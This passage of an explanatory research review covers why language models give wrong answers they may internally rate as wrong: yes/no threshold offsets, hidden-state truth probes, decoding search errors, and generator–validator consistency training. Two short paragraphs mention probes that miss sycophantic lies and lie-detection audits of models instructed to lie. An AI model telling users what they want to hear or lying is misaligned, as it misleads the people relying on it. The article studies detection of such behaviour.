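|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 3.9 | 0.98 | YES | 1.3 | YES |
| true | 3.4 | 0.97 | YES | 0.8 | YES |
| false | 3.1 | 0.96 | YES | 0.5 | YES |
| true | 2.8 | 0.94 | YES | 0.2 | YES |
| false | 2.4 | 0.92 | YES | −0.2 | NO |
| false | 2.0 | 0.88 | YES | −0.6 | NO |

A true conclusion has a higher margin than a false one in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But every margin is positive, so the model always answers YES and gets three out of six right. Subtracting 2.6 from each margin leaves the order and the AUC unchanged but makes the two lowest margins negative, so five of the six answers are now right.

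The average margin in this example is about 2.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so the average lies 4.7 standard deviations above zero. This distance is the threshold offset. For Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6, and none of the 1,200 margins fell below zero.

Villuri and colleagues fitted the number to subtract on 29 proof patterns and applied it to the thirtieth. The number was about 2.93 each time, and subtracting it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin instead worked equally well, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are true.

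Accuracy stops there because the ranking is imperfect. If the margins of true and false conclusions form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 limits accuracy to about 80%. The probe's AUC of 0.964 would limit accuracy to about 90%, and its measured accuracy was 89.8%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as subtracting a constant from the margin. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79, so the examples did reorder some trials. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90%, so reasoning probably adds computation that shifting a threshold can't.

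The offset depends heavily on how the researchers ask the question. They tested five models from three families, using 90 combinations of model, phrasing, option order and answer words such as YES and NO. Accuracy fell as the offset grew (Spearman correlation −0.93) and was at chance when the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. Some of this relation is unavoidable, because a large enough offset makes the model give the same answer every time. More informatively, the AUC of the margin varied much less than accuracy did within each model. A threshold fitted to one phrasing also gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on another phrasing with a very different offset.

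Another 30 combinations used arbitrary letters as answers, and some of these failed in a different way. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

Training on human preferences did not create the offset. Before that training, Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES nearly every time.

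### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe distinguishes three possible causes. If the margin ranks well, the model is miscalibrated, and a new threshold will help. If only the probe ranks well, the information is concealed, and recovering it requires access to the hidden states. If neither ranks well, the information is absent, at least in any form a linear probe can detect. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, with a concealed part that accounts for 0.076 of AUC.

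The researchers also built a task in which the candidate answer alone gives no clue to whether it is correct. An ant starts at a fixed point and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the candidate gives its final position. Each wrong position was the correct end point of some other path, and a probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

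That lead of 0.118 is larger than the lead on the logic task, although the probe is much weaker here. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The logic results fit this conclusion better than the short-path results do, even though the path task has the stricter control.

On the logic task, the probe's lead shrinks as models grow:

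| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's written answers are worse than the middle one's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, though its margins were fine. The probe's lead of 0.008 over the margin is barely distinguishable from zero, but there was little room for improvement, since the margin puts only about 2% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe about 1%. For the 4B model, the probe correctly judged about 52 of the 82 trials that the model got wrong, but made about 30 errors on trials that the model got right.

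All of this evidence comes from artificial tasks in English and models of at most eight billion parameters, and it covers only verification. A threshold offset can explain why a model calls every answer correct, but not why it writes "BMW" instead of "Volvo", because writing an answer doesn't involve a yes-or-no threshold.

### When the model writes its own answer

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to the setting of most earlier probing studies. Probes on the hidden states seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. But a classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, did as well or better.

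The ten features reached an AUC of 0.870 on new problems and the probe reached 0.856 when correctness was judged by matching keywords. When the labels came from two stronger language models, the features beat the probe by 12 to 13 points for the 4B model, and adding the hidden states to the features brought no improvement. The models being tested often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their errors were visible in the text. The keyword labels also depended partly on an answer's wording, so a probe could score well by detecting that wording. The labels from the stronger models were stricter and reduced the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

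A probe's score in this setting can't establish that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but the result doesn't show that they lack it. The result may also be specific to models that fail so visibly. In trivia, a wrong name is as short and complete as a right one, so length and format should help a probe less there than on logical conclusions.

Other comparisons of probes with simple baselines give mixed results. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 for a probe that detects failed reasoning, against 0.77 to 0.78 for eleven features of the text. Adding the probe's score to those features improved detection. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared ways to detect made-up answers in seven models, and simple measures of output confidence did better than probes in every model above 410 million parameters.

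Probes may also predict correctness by detecting how difficult a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probed a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe reading the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it stated an answer, predicted success on logic puzzles with an AUC of 0.758. On a second set of puzzles, the model's confidence in its tokens, combined with simple facts about each question, predicted success about as well as the probe did.

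Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty equal. The probe still scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs, though there were only 73 pairs. A second language model, trained to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well, so the visible text also contained much of the signal.

### What ranking within one question settles

The K score used by Gekhman and colleagues also compares answers to a single question, so question difficulty can't explain their gap. A threshold offset can't explain it either, because shifting every candidate's prompted rating towards "correct" by the same amount leaves K unchanged. The scores they compared included the prompted rating, so a good ranking in the output margin would have appeared in their results. In Villuri and colleagues' terms, the gap is concealed information, not miscalibration.

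Their design does not rule out that the probe relied on surface cues in the answers. The comparison includes no text-only classifier, and the correct candidates often came from a different source than the wrong ones. In 64% of the questions, the researchers had added the reference answer. The correct answers used to train the probe also matched the dataset's wording exactly. The probe could have learned what a name from that dataset looks like, and then scored the added answers higher because of their form.

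A second result avoids this problem because it uses only answers that the models wrote. Picking the candidate with the highest internal rating gave an accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for the candidate with the highest generation score and 21.2% for greedy decoding. Adding the missing reference answers to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. The smaller gain on model-written answers is good evidence that the probe adds something, but without a text-only baseline we can't tell how much of the larger gain is knowledge.

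The probe also keeps the advantage of having been trained on labelled examples. A better threshold could not have raised the K of the prompted rating, but examples in the prompt might have. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, such examples changed the ranking of some trials.

### Truth or familiarity?

A probe might also detect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject, which it often does when its answer is correct. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect this kind of recall. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association leads to the right answer when the question is where he studied or worked, but the wrong one when it is where he was born.

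They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about 12,000 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers into two groups by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

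| Llama 3 8B: AUC for telling errors from correct answers | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All four methods work well when the model has little relevant information. When a learned association causes the error, the answer's probability and the subject's popularity are useless, and the best probe is mediocre. A high average score can therefore hide a failure on the errors most like answering "BMW" for the Volvo B58.

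The states may still contain some information about truth, since 0.69 is well above chance, which is where the answer's probability scores. The probes in the table also read the states before the model had written its answer, so they could not test how well the answer fits the question, as Gekhman and colleagues' probe can. The candidate answers that their probe ranks all concern the same subject, so familiarity with the subject alone can't rank them, but familiarity with a particular answer could.

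How clearly a model's internal states separate true statements from false ones also depends on how familiar the wording is. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, rearranged their word order or translated them, then trained new probes on the altered versions. An old probe can fail on new wording because it learned the wrong cue, but if a new probe also fails, the states separate true from false less clearly than before.

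On simple statements, the probes and the prompted rating for Llama 3.1 8B all started with an AUC of at least 0.96. All declined as the text became less predictable to the model, and the prompted rating declined faster than the probes. The decline was about as steep on exam questions the model answered correctly. So a model can answer a question correctly even though its internal ratings depend on how the question is worded.

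### Do truth probes transfer between datasets?

A probe that detects truth in general should work on subjects and tasks it was not trained on. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets and tested each on all the others. Probes trained on any of three sets of factual questions worked on the other two, but probes for biology and maths did not transfer well. Most pairs of probes had weights that pointed in very different directions. Probes trained on six datasets also did clearly worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

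Small changes to the test statements can also make a trained probe fail. Azizian and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which adding negations lowered the probe's accuracy by about 20%. Haller and colleagues found no such loss when they trained a new probe on negated statements, so the information was still in the model and the old probe had failed to detect it.

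*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports a middle position. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each. This is compatible with the failures that Azizian and colleagues found, because it is easier to find a direction that works for several known tasks than one that works for a new task. Transfer to sycophantic lies was better in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so chat training seems to make some of the signals less alike.

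More training data doesn't necessarily help a probe generalize. In the lie-detection tests of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes on hidden states began to get worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies after about 560 training examples, while still improving on familiar ones. With 3,000 examples, the gap in AUC between familiar and unfamiliar lies ranged from 0.18 to 0.49 for Llama 3.3 70B. Lying on instruction differs from failing to produce a known fact, but in both cases a probe's score on its own task can't be carried over to another.

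### A judgement that precedes the question

The second objection, that a model may not use what a probe can read, needs a different kind of evidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens between a model's answer and its judgment of that answer. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions by greedy decoding and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct, Y or N.

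Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right. It accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-0.6B leaned towards YES more strongly, and in both models the lean depended on which answers they were judging. On a smaller set of questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, but only 31% of plausible wrong answers from another source and 2% of answers to unrelated questions.

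The probe read the state at the line break directly after the answer, when the model had processed the question and answer but not the request to judge them. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the later output margin between Y and N, but at only 0.21 with the log-probability of the answer. Among wrong answers, the correlation with log-probability fell to 0.02. So the information behind the prompted rating is largely present before the request for a rating, and it is only weakly related to how likely the model was to produce the answer.

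The researchers trained this probe to predict the model's own Y or N, so the 0.91 is not independent evidence that the signal tracks truth. A probe that predicts a verdict well should correlate with the strength of that verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. Probes also transferred between tasks in only one direction. A probe trained on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUC of 0.934 on trivia, but the trivia probe reached only 0.587 on the other task.

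Another of their tests comes closer to measuring what the model knows. After the verdict, the model could give a second answer, and in 856 cases it replaced a wrong answer with a new one. About a third of the new answers were correct. The model's stated confidence, the probability of its first answer and the strength of its verdict could not predict which ones. A probe at the line break predicted them weakly, with an AUC of 0.614. The equivalent AUC was 0.81 to 0.86 for wrong answers from other sources, where the researchers had many more cases.

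The researchers also intervened in the network by scrambling the representation of the answer, which made the model unable to detect errors, and then restoring the original state at one position at a time. Restoring the state at the line break in a middle layer recovered about 74% of the lost ability, so the model can use what is stored there. Restoring it at either of two later positions recovered nothing, although probes could decode the verdict from both.

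## Is the fault in picking one string from the probabilities?

A language model spreads its probability over a huge number of possible answers, but a user sees only one. Some wrong answers might therefore come from how a decoding rule picks that answer rather than from the probabilities themselves. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. A correct answer's probability can also be split across several wordings, leaving each one less probable than a wrong string. Some questions have many right answers, including a few that a model would rate correct but rarely generates.

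### Greedy decoding and whole-answer search

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable string when a likely first token has only unlikely continuations, but that isn't always a loss. Suppose it starts with token A, which has probability 0.55, and produces a string with probability 0.22, while a string starting with token B has probability 0.405. If every string starting with A expresses the same answer, that answer has a total probability of 0.55, so greedy decoding has picked the more probable answer.

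*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, classifies greedy decoding as an approximate search for the most probable text. Beam search is a wider approximation that keeps several partial texts at each step, often ten, instead of one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) measured how often both methods miss the most probable translation in machine translation. Nobody can list every possible translation, but an extra token can never raise a text's probability. They could therefore abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete one, and still be sure of finding the most probable translation.

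An exact search for the most probable German translations of 2,169 English sentences showed that greedy decoding had missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences. Beam search missed it for 57.7% with a beam width of 10 and for 53.6% with a width of 100.

Finding the most probable translation made the results far worse, however. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty, meaning the model scored stopping immediately above writing anything. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, fell from 30.3 with the ten-wide beam to 2.1 with exact search. On a subset of the sentences, the researchers also forced exact search to match the length of the beam's translation. Both methods then scored 37.0, so missing more probable translations of that length had not measurably hurt the beam's results.

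Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model would behave like this. Suppose a task has N equally common good outputs, but a share ε of the training examples instead contain one of ten equally common faulty outputs, such as an empty reply. Each good output then has a probability of (1 − ε)/N, and each faulty one has ε/10. For a sentence with 20 good translations, a faulty output becomes the most probable only when ε exceeds one third. For a scientific abstract that people could write in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, ε only has to exceed about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Exact search would then return a faulty output every time, even though sampling would almost never produce one.

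They repeated the exact search on LLaMA-7B with 1,000 instructions, and the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of them. For two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The prompts for which LLaMA's most probable output was not empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer. The problem is therefore mildest for the questions this gap usually concerns, and a better search could in principle help with them.

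### How much search gains on factual questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested this by using several rules to choose one answer from the 1,000 they had sampled for each question. The table gives the percentage of each rule's choices that were correct.

| Rule for choosing the answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
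| Random choice | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest generation score | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest internal rating | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest internal rating, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Picking the sample with the highest generation score is close to an exact search for the most probable answer. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of never turning up in 1,000 samples, so the samples are likely to miss the most probable answer only if every answer has a very low probability. Majority vote should give nearly the same result, because how often an answer turns up estimates its probability.

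This near-exact search raised average accuracy by 1.1 points over greedy decoding. The improvement was statistically significant in all three models, so greedy decoding misses some correct answers even when they are only a few tokens long. But choosing perfectly among a thousand attempts would have gained 23 points, about twenty times as much. Some of that gain would probably come from lucky guesses, which are bound to occur in that many attempts, rather than from facts the model had learned.

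The rows for the internal rating show a different limit, which is that the samples sometimes lack the reference answer. Adding it helps the probe, but it can hardly help a rule that picks the most probable answer, because an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples almost always has a lower generation score than one that did. For the Volvo B58, "BMW" is already the most probable string, so a better search would return it again.

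Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, are more optimistic that the probabilities contain the correct answer. In one of their examples, a model names "Seattle" as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to "Olympia", the correct answer. On questions from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia, they report that the correct answer was Llama 3 8B's most probable token for 17.2% of questions and among its five most probable tokens for 57.9%.

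The detailed results give lower rates for the top five tokens, from 36.9% for obscure subjects to 48.3% for popular ones. Even these rates are inflated, because a token counted as a hit if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "land" would match Finland, Poland and Iceland. The rate reached about 90% for the top 100 tokens, but a hundred tokens give many chances for an accidental match.

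Tao and colleagues' prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure", and more than half of Llama 3 8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure" or otherwise uninformative. To find out how often the model would otherwise have answered correctly, the researchers blocked the "unsure" tokens and let it continue from the most probable token that remained. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on popular subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama 3 70B gained the most, going from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral 7B gained almost nothing. This suggests that a correct token is often near the top of the list, but so are wrong ones, and their probabilities only partly help to tell them apart.

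### One meaning, several strings

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what happens when something suddenly blocks blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct and mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.30, "myocardial infarction" 0.10 and "a heart attack" 0.08, but gives 0.35 to "cardiac arrest", a different condition in which the heart stops beating. The correct answers total 0.48, but the most probable single string is "cardiac arrest", so even exact search would return the wrong answer. The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning.

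*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and studied it in multiple-choice tests, where a model can choose the wrong option because it puts more probability on a wording that isn't listed. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options including "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". "Bathtub" isn't an option, but it takes probability that might otherwise go to "whirlpool bath". GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A."

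To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divided each answer's probability by the probability it has without the question:

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt can be as short as "the answer is:". An unusual phrase has a low probability after both the question and the neutral prompt, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33% to 58%. But on the easier questions of another science test, accuracy fell from 74% to 63%.

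A better score doesn't prove that competing wordings caused the errors, so Holtzman and colleagues tested this by removing the competition. Their questions asked about causes, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Normally the model scores each reason as a continuation of "The bar closed because". In a flipped version, the model is given each reason in turn and scores the same words after it, "the bar closed". Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the reason from about −16 to −20 in the normal version but made no visible difference in the flipped one.

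They conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does poorly, but their accuracy figures support this less well than the example does. If they were right, flipping the questions should have made plain probability more accurate, but it did so in only four of eight models. Accuracy fell in three and stayed the same in one. In the largest model it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the correction had raised it to 89.2%. Flipping can make a sentence less natural, which might hide some of the benefit, but the correction may also work for another reason, such as removing a preference for stock phrases.

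*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows how to set an upper limit on the effect of competition between synonyms. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for every other string. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for puddles would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. When the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, competition can't change the model's choice.

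Using this rule on three sets of multiple-choice questions, they found that competition could have affected at most 5% of choices by instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two worked examples. Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally reduced accuracy under those conditions. The 5% limit doesn't apply to open questions, where the prompt doesn't specify the wording of the answer, but the same arithmetic works for a single question. In the Volvo question, the alternatives to "BMW" have a combined probability of 0.239, so even if all of them were names for Volvo, "BMW" would still win with 0.761.

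### Many right answers, some of them rarely said

A chemist asked to name one of the seven noble gases will probably say helium or neon and almost never oganesson, a synthetic element, despite knowing that oganesson belongs to the group. A generation score therefore combines how likely an answer is to be right with how readily people say it, while a rating should reflect only how likely the answer is to be right.

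Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had developed RankAlign, worked out how the two should be related in an ideal speaker whose beliefs are consistent but uncertain. The speaker has a set of possible belief states, each of which marks every possible answer to a question as valid or invalid, and gives each state a probability. Before replying, the speaker draws one state according to these probabilities. If the request is for a right answer, the speaker picks one that the state marks as valid, and if it is for a wrong answer, one that the state marks as invalid. For a given answer y:

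- V(y) is the total probability of the belief states that mark y as valid. It is the speaker's rating of y.
- G(y) is the probability that the speaker says y when the request is for a right answer.
- W(y) is the probability that the speaker says y when the request is for a wrong answer.
- a(y) is the average probability of picking y in response to a request for a right answer, taken over the states that mark y as valid and weighted by their probabilities.
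- b(y) is the corresponding average for a request for a wrong answer, taken over the states that mark y as invalid.

The theorem gives the odds that y is valid:

V(y) / (1 − V(y)) = [G(y) / W(y)] × r(y), where r(y) = b(y) / a(y)

When the request is for a right answer, the speaker can say y only in a state that marks it as valid. Those states have total probability V(y), and in them the speaker picks y with average probability a(y), so G(y) = V(y) × a(y). By the same reasoning, W(y) = (1 − V(y)) × b(y). Dividing the first equation by the second gives G(y)/W(y) = [V(y)/(1 − V(y))] × [a(y)/b(y)], and multiplying both sides by b(y)/a(y) gives the theorem. To avoid dividing by zero, V(y) must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the speaker must have some chance of saying y under each request.

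Suppose a speaker is 90% sure that the noble gases are the group containing helium and oganesson, and gives the remaining 10% to the group containing chlorine and tennessine, which are in fact halogens. Suppose also that these four elements are the only possible answers. Whichever group the speaker picks from, and whichever kind of answer is requested, the speaker names the familiar element (helium or chlorine) 99 times in 100 and the obscure one once.

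| Answer | Rating V | G (right answer requested) | W (wrong answer requested) | G / W | V / (1 − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helium | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.099 | 9 | 9 |
| oganesson | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 9 | 9 |
| chlorine | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.891 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| tennessine | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

For helium, G is 0.9 × 0.99 and W is 0.1 × 0.99. Here a and b are equal for every answer, so r is 1 and the last two columns match.

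When asked for a noble gas, this speaker says "chlorine" eleven times as often as "oganesson", despite rating oganesson at 0.9 and chlorine at 0.1. Generation scores rank the correct answer higher in three of the four pairs, for a K of 0.75, while ratings do so in all four, for a K of 1. Comparing the two K values would therefore show a gap even though the speaker's beliefs are consistent. Dividing G by W removes the gap, because familiarity raises both by the same factor.

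Consistency therefore doesn't require the strong correlation between raw generation scores and ratings that RankAlign aimed for. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, this harmless cause could also explain some of the probe's lead over generation scores, but not its lead over the prompted rating, because an ideal speaker's rating doesn't depend on how familiar an answer is.

Unfamiliar wording may explain why Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses", but it doesn't explain how a model could write "BMW" with a probability of 0.761 while rating "Volvo" at 0.926. Since a(y) can't be larger than 1, a consistent speaker's probability of saying an answer, G(y), can't be larger than its rating, V(y). A consistent speaker who says "BMW" with a probability of 0.761 must therefore rate it at 0.761 or more. Because the bus has only one maker, the same speaker can't rate "Volvo" above 0.239. Gemma's prompted ratings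 were 0.941 for "BMW" and 0.926 for "Volvo". Each rating is compatible with its own generation score, but together they add up to far more than 1, which is impossible for a consistent speaker.

### Can "give a wrong answer" prompts supply the correction?

To apply the theorem to a language model, Rodriguez and colleagues estimate V by asking for a yes-or-no judgement, G by asking the question, and W by asking for an incorrect answer. They set r to 1, assuming that an answer's familiarity has the same effect under both requests. They can't check this directly because, even in simple cases, r depends on averages over belief states that nobody can observe.

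To rank answers to a single question, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that r is the same for every answer, whatever its value. For most questions, r is probably far below 1, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A speaker who chose evenly among 7 right answers or among 7,000 wrong ones would have an r of (1/7,000)/(1/7), or 0.001. Leaving out r would change every corrected score equally and keep their order.

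The correction goes wrong when r differs between answers. Suppose the speaker in the example, when asked for a wrong answer, picks the obscure element as often as the familiar one, as somebody writing a quiz might. W is then 0.05 for both helium and oganesson and 0.45 for both chlorine and tennessine. The ratio G/W becomes 17.8 for helium, 0.22 for chlorine and 0.18 for oganesson, so chlorine ranks above oganesson, as it did in the raw scores. The true odds for oganesson are still 9, but the correction leaves out r, which is now 50 for oganesson.

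Language models don't always treat a request for a wrong answer as the theorem requires. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) asked a model for incorrect answers, to use as training data for a different experiment, and then had it make each one worse three times. Another model rated the results, which for maths ranged from mostly correct solutions to nonsense. The repeated rewriting widened this range, but a model that replies with a mostly correct solution may be breaking the rule that W covers only answers the speaker considers invalid. Nonsense replies also use up probability that should reflect how readily the model gives ordinary wrong answers.

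The prompts can still be useful. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, had already tried them on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, replacing "Answer:" with "Incorrect Answer:" at the end of the question. One of their methods ranks each option by G/(G + W), which gives the same order as G/W. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, this raised accuracy from 47.3% to 56.5% for the smaller model and from 51.9% to 59.3% for the larger one. On reading questions from high-school English exams, the gains were 7 and 11 points. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, accuracy did not change. On a test of whether models prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, accuracy rose by 8 points for the smaller model and fell by 2 for the larger.

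Rodriguez and colleagues compared this correction with one that needs less computation, which divides G by the answer's probability when no question is given, much as Holtzman and colleagues had done. They tested both before any training, on three tasks: following detailed instructions, writing Python functions, and naming members of a category, such as kinds of furniture. According to the theorem, corrected scores should agree with the model's own ratings, so the correlation between the two is the most direct test.

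| Task and model | Raw generation score | Corrected without a question | Corrected with a wrong-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 0.163 | 0.440 | 0.253 |
| Python, Gemma 4 31B | 0.341 | 0.224 | 0.385 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 0.315 | 0.500 | 0.480 |

The wrong-answer prompt improved the correlation on all three tasks, but on instructions it helped much less than the correction that needs less computation, which no such theorem supports. That second correction reduced the correlation on Python, although the paper's text reports an improvement on every task. Both corrections made the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On categories, for example, the wrong-answer prompt raised the AUC from 0.669 to 0.812. The corrections therefore remove a fair part of the measured generator–validator gap without changing the model. The wrong-answer prompt's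 uneven results suggest that it measures W poorly on some tasks, or that r varies between answers.

### Training with the corrected score

FLORA, the training method that Rodriguez and colleagues built on this result, teaches a model's generation scores to follow its ratings. RankAlign had mainly worked in the opposite direction. FLORA takes two answers to the same question whose ratings clearly differ and reduces the loss

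−log σ(s(higher) − s(lower))

where s is the logarithm of the corrected generation score, "higher" and "lower" refer to the answers' ratings, and σ is the same function as in the formula for the internal rating. The loss shrinks as the higher-rated answer pulls ahead. FLORA also trains the model on labelled examples to write correct answers and to judge answers correctly, and it drops pairs in which a label contradicts the rating.

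The researchers tested one version with each correction and compared these versions with RankAlign, consistency fine-tuning and ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled examples. The table shows how well the corrected generation scores separated right from wrong answers to the same question, measured by AUC. At test time, every model, including the one with no extra training, used whichever correction worked best for the task.

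| Task and model | No training | Best other method | FLORA, no-question correction | FLORA, wrong-answer correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.851 | 0.608 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.693 | 0.754 | 0.796 | 0.660 |
| Python, Gemma 4 31B | 0.729 | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.942 |
| Python, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.657 | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.889 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 0.812 | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.923 |
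| Categories, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.735 | 0.882 | 0.873 | 0.882 |

The better version of FLORA came first in four of the six comparisons and tied in one. On Python with Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning clearly beat both versions. The version with the wrong-answer correction, which follows the theorem more closely, made both models worse at ranking answers to the instruction task than they were without training. It did best on Python with Gemma 4, where it also raised the correlation between generation scores and ratings from 0.224 to 0.763. The best method outside FLORA reached 0.490.

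Some of FLORA's advantage over RankAlign could come from the labelled examples, which RankAlign doesn't use. To isolate the effect of the frequency correction, the researchers trained models without it and changed nothing else. The AUC was lower on every task, by about 0.06 on Python and instructions and 0.02 on categories. The Python test especially favoured this correction, because the researchers had made the correct solutions less probable by rewriting them with variable names in capitals.

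With FLORA, the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no ratings rose by up to 17 points on instructions and Python and fell by at most 2.5 points on categories, so its gains didn't come from damaging the models' judgement.

These results all concern ranking a fixed list of answers. A corrected score can rise because the probability it divides by has fallen, without the answer becoming any more likely to appear when somebody asks the question. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any improvement in the answers greedy decoding produces.

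## Do answers that were common in training crowd out correct ones?

The theorem about the ideal speaker shows that frequency can affect a model's answers harmlessly. People name helium more often than oganesson, and a model that imitates them will too. A stronger claim is that frequency makes wrong answers more probable than right ones.

Training minimizes a language model's loss, which at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose "BMW" follows some context in 90 of 100 training texts and "Volvo" follows it in the other 10. The model gets its lowest average loss by giving them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whichever answer is correct. Reversing these probabilities would raise the average loss from 0.33 to 2.08.

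Few training texts contain the exact question a user asks, so the model also has to generalise from similar texts. If most texts containing "B58" are about a BMW engine, "BMW" may become a more probable answer to a question about the Volvo B58, a bus, even though those texts are all true. A better model would learn that "Volvo" changes what "B58" refers to. But when people often give the wrong answer to the question itself, better prediction doesn't help, because the wrong answer is then what the model should predict.

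### Falsehoods that people repeat

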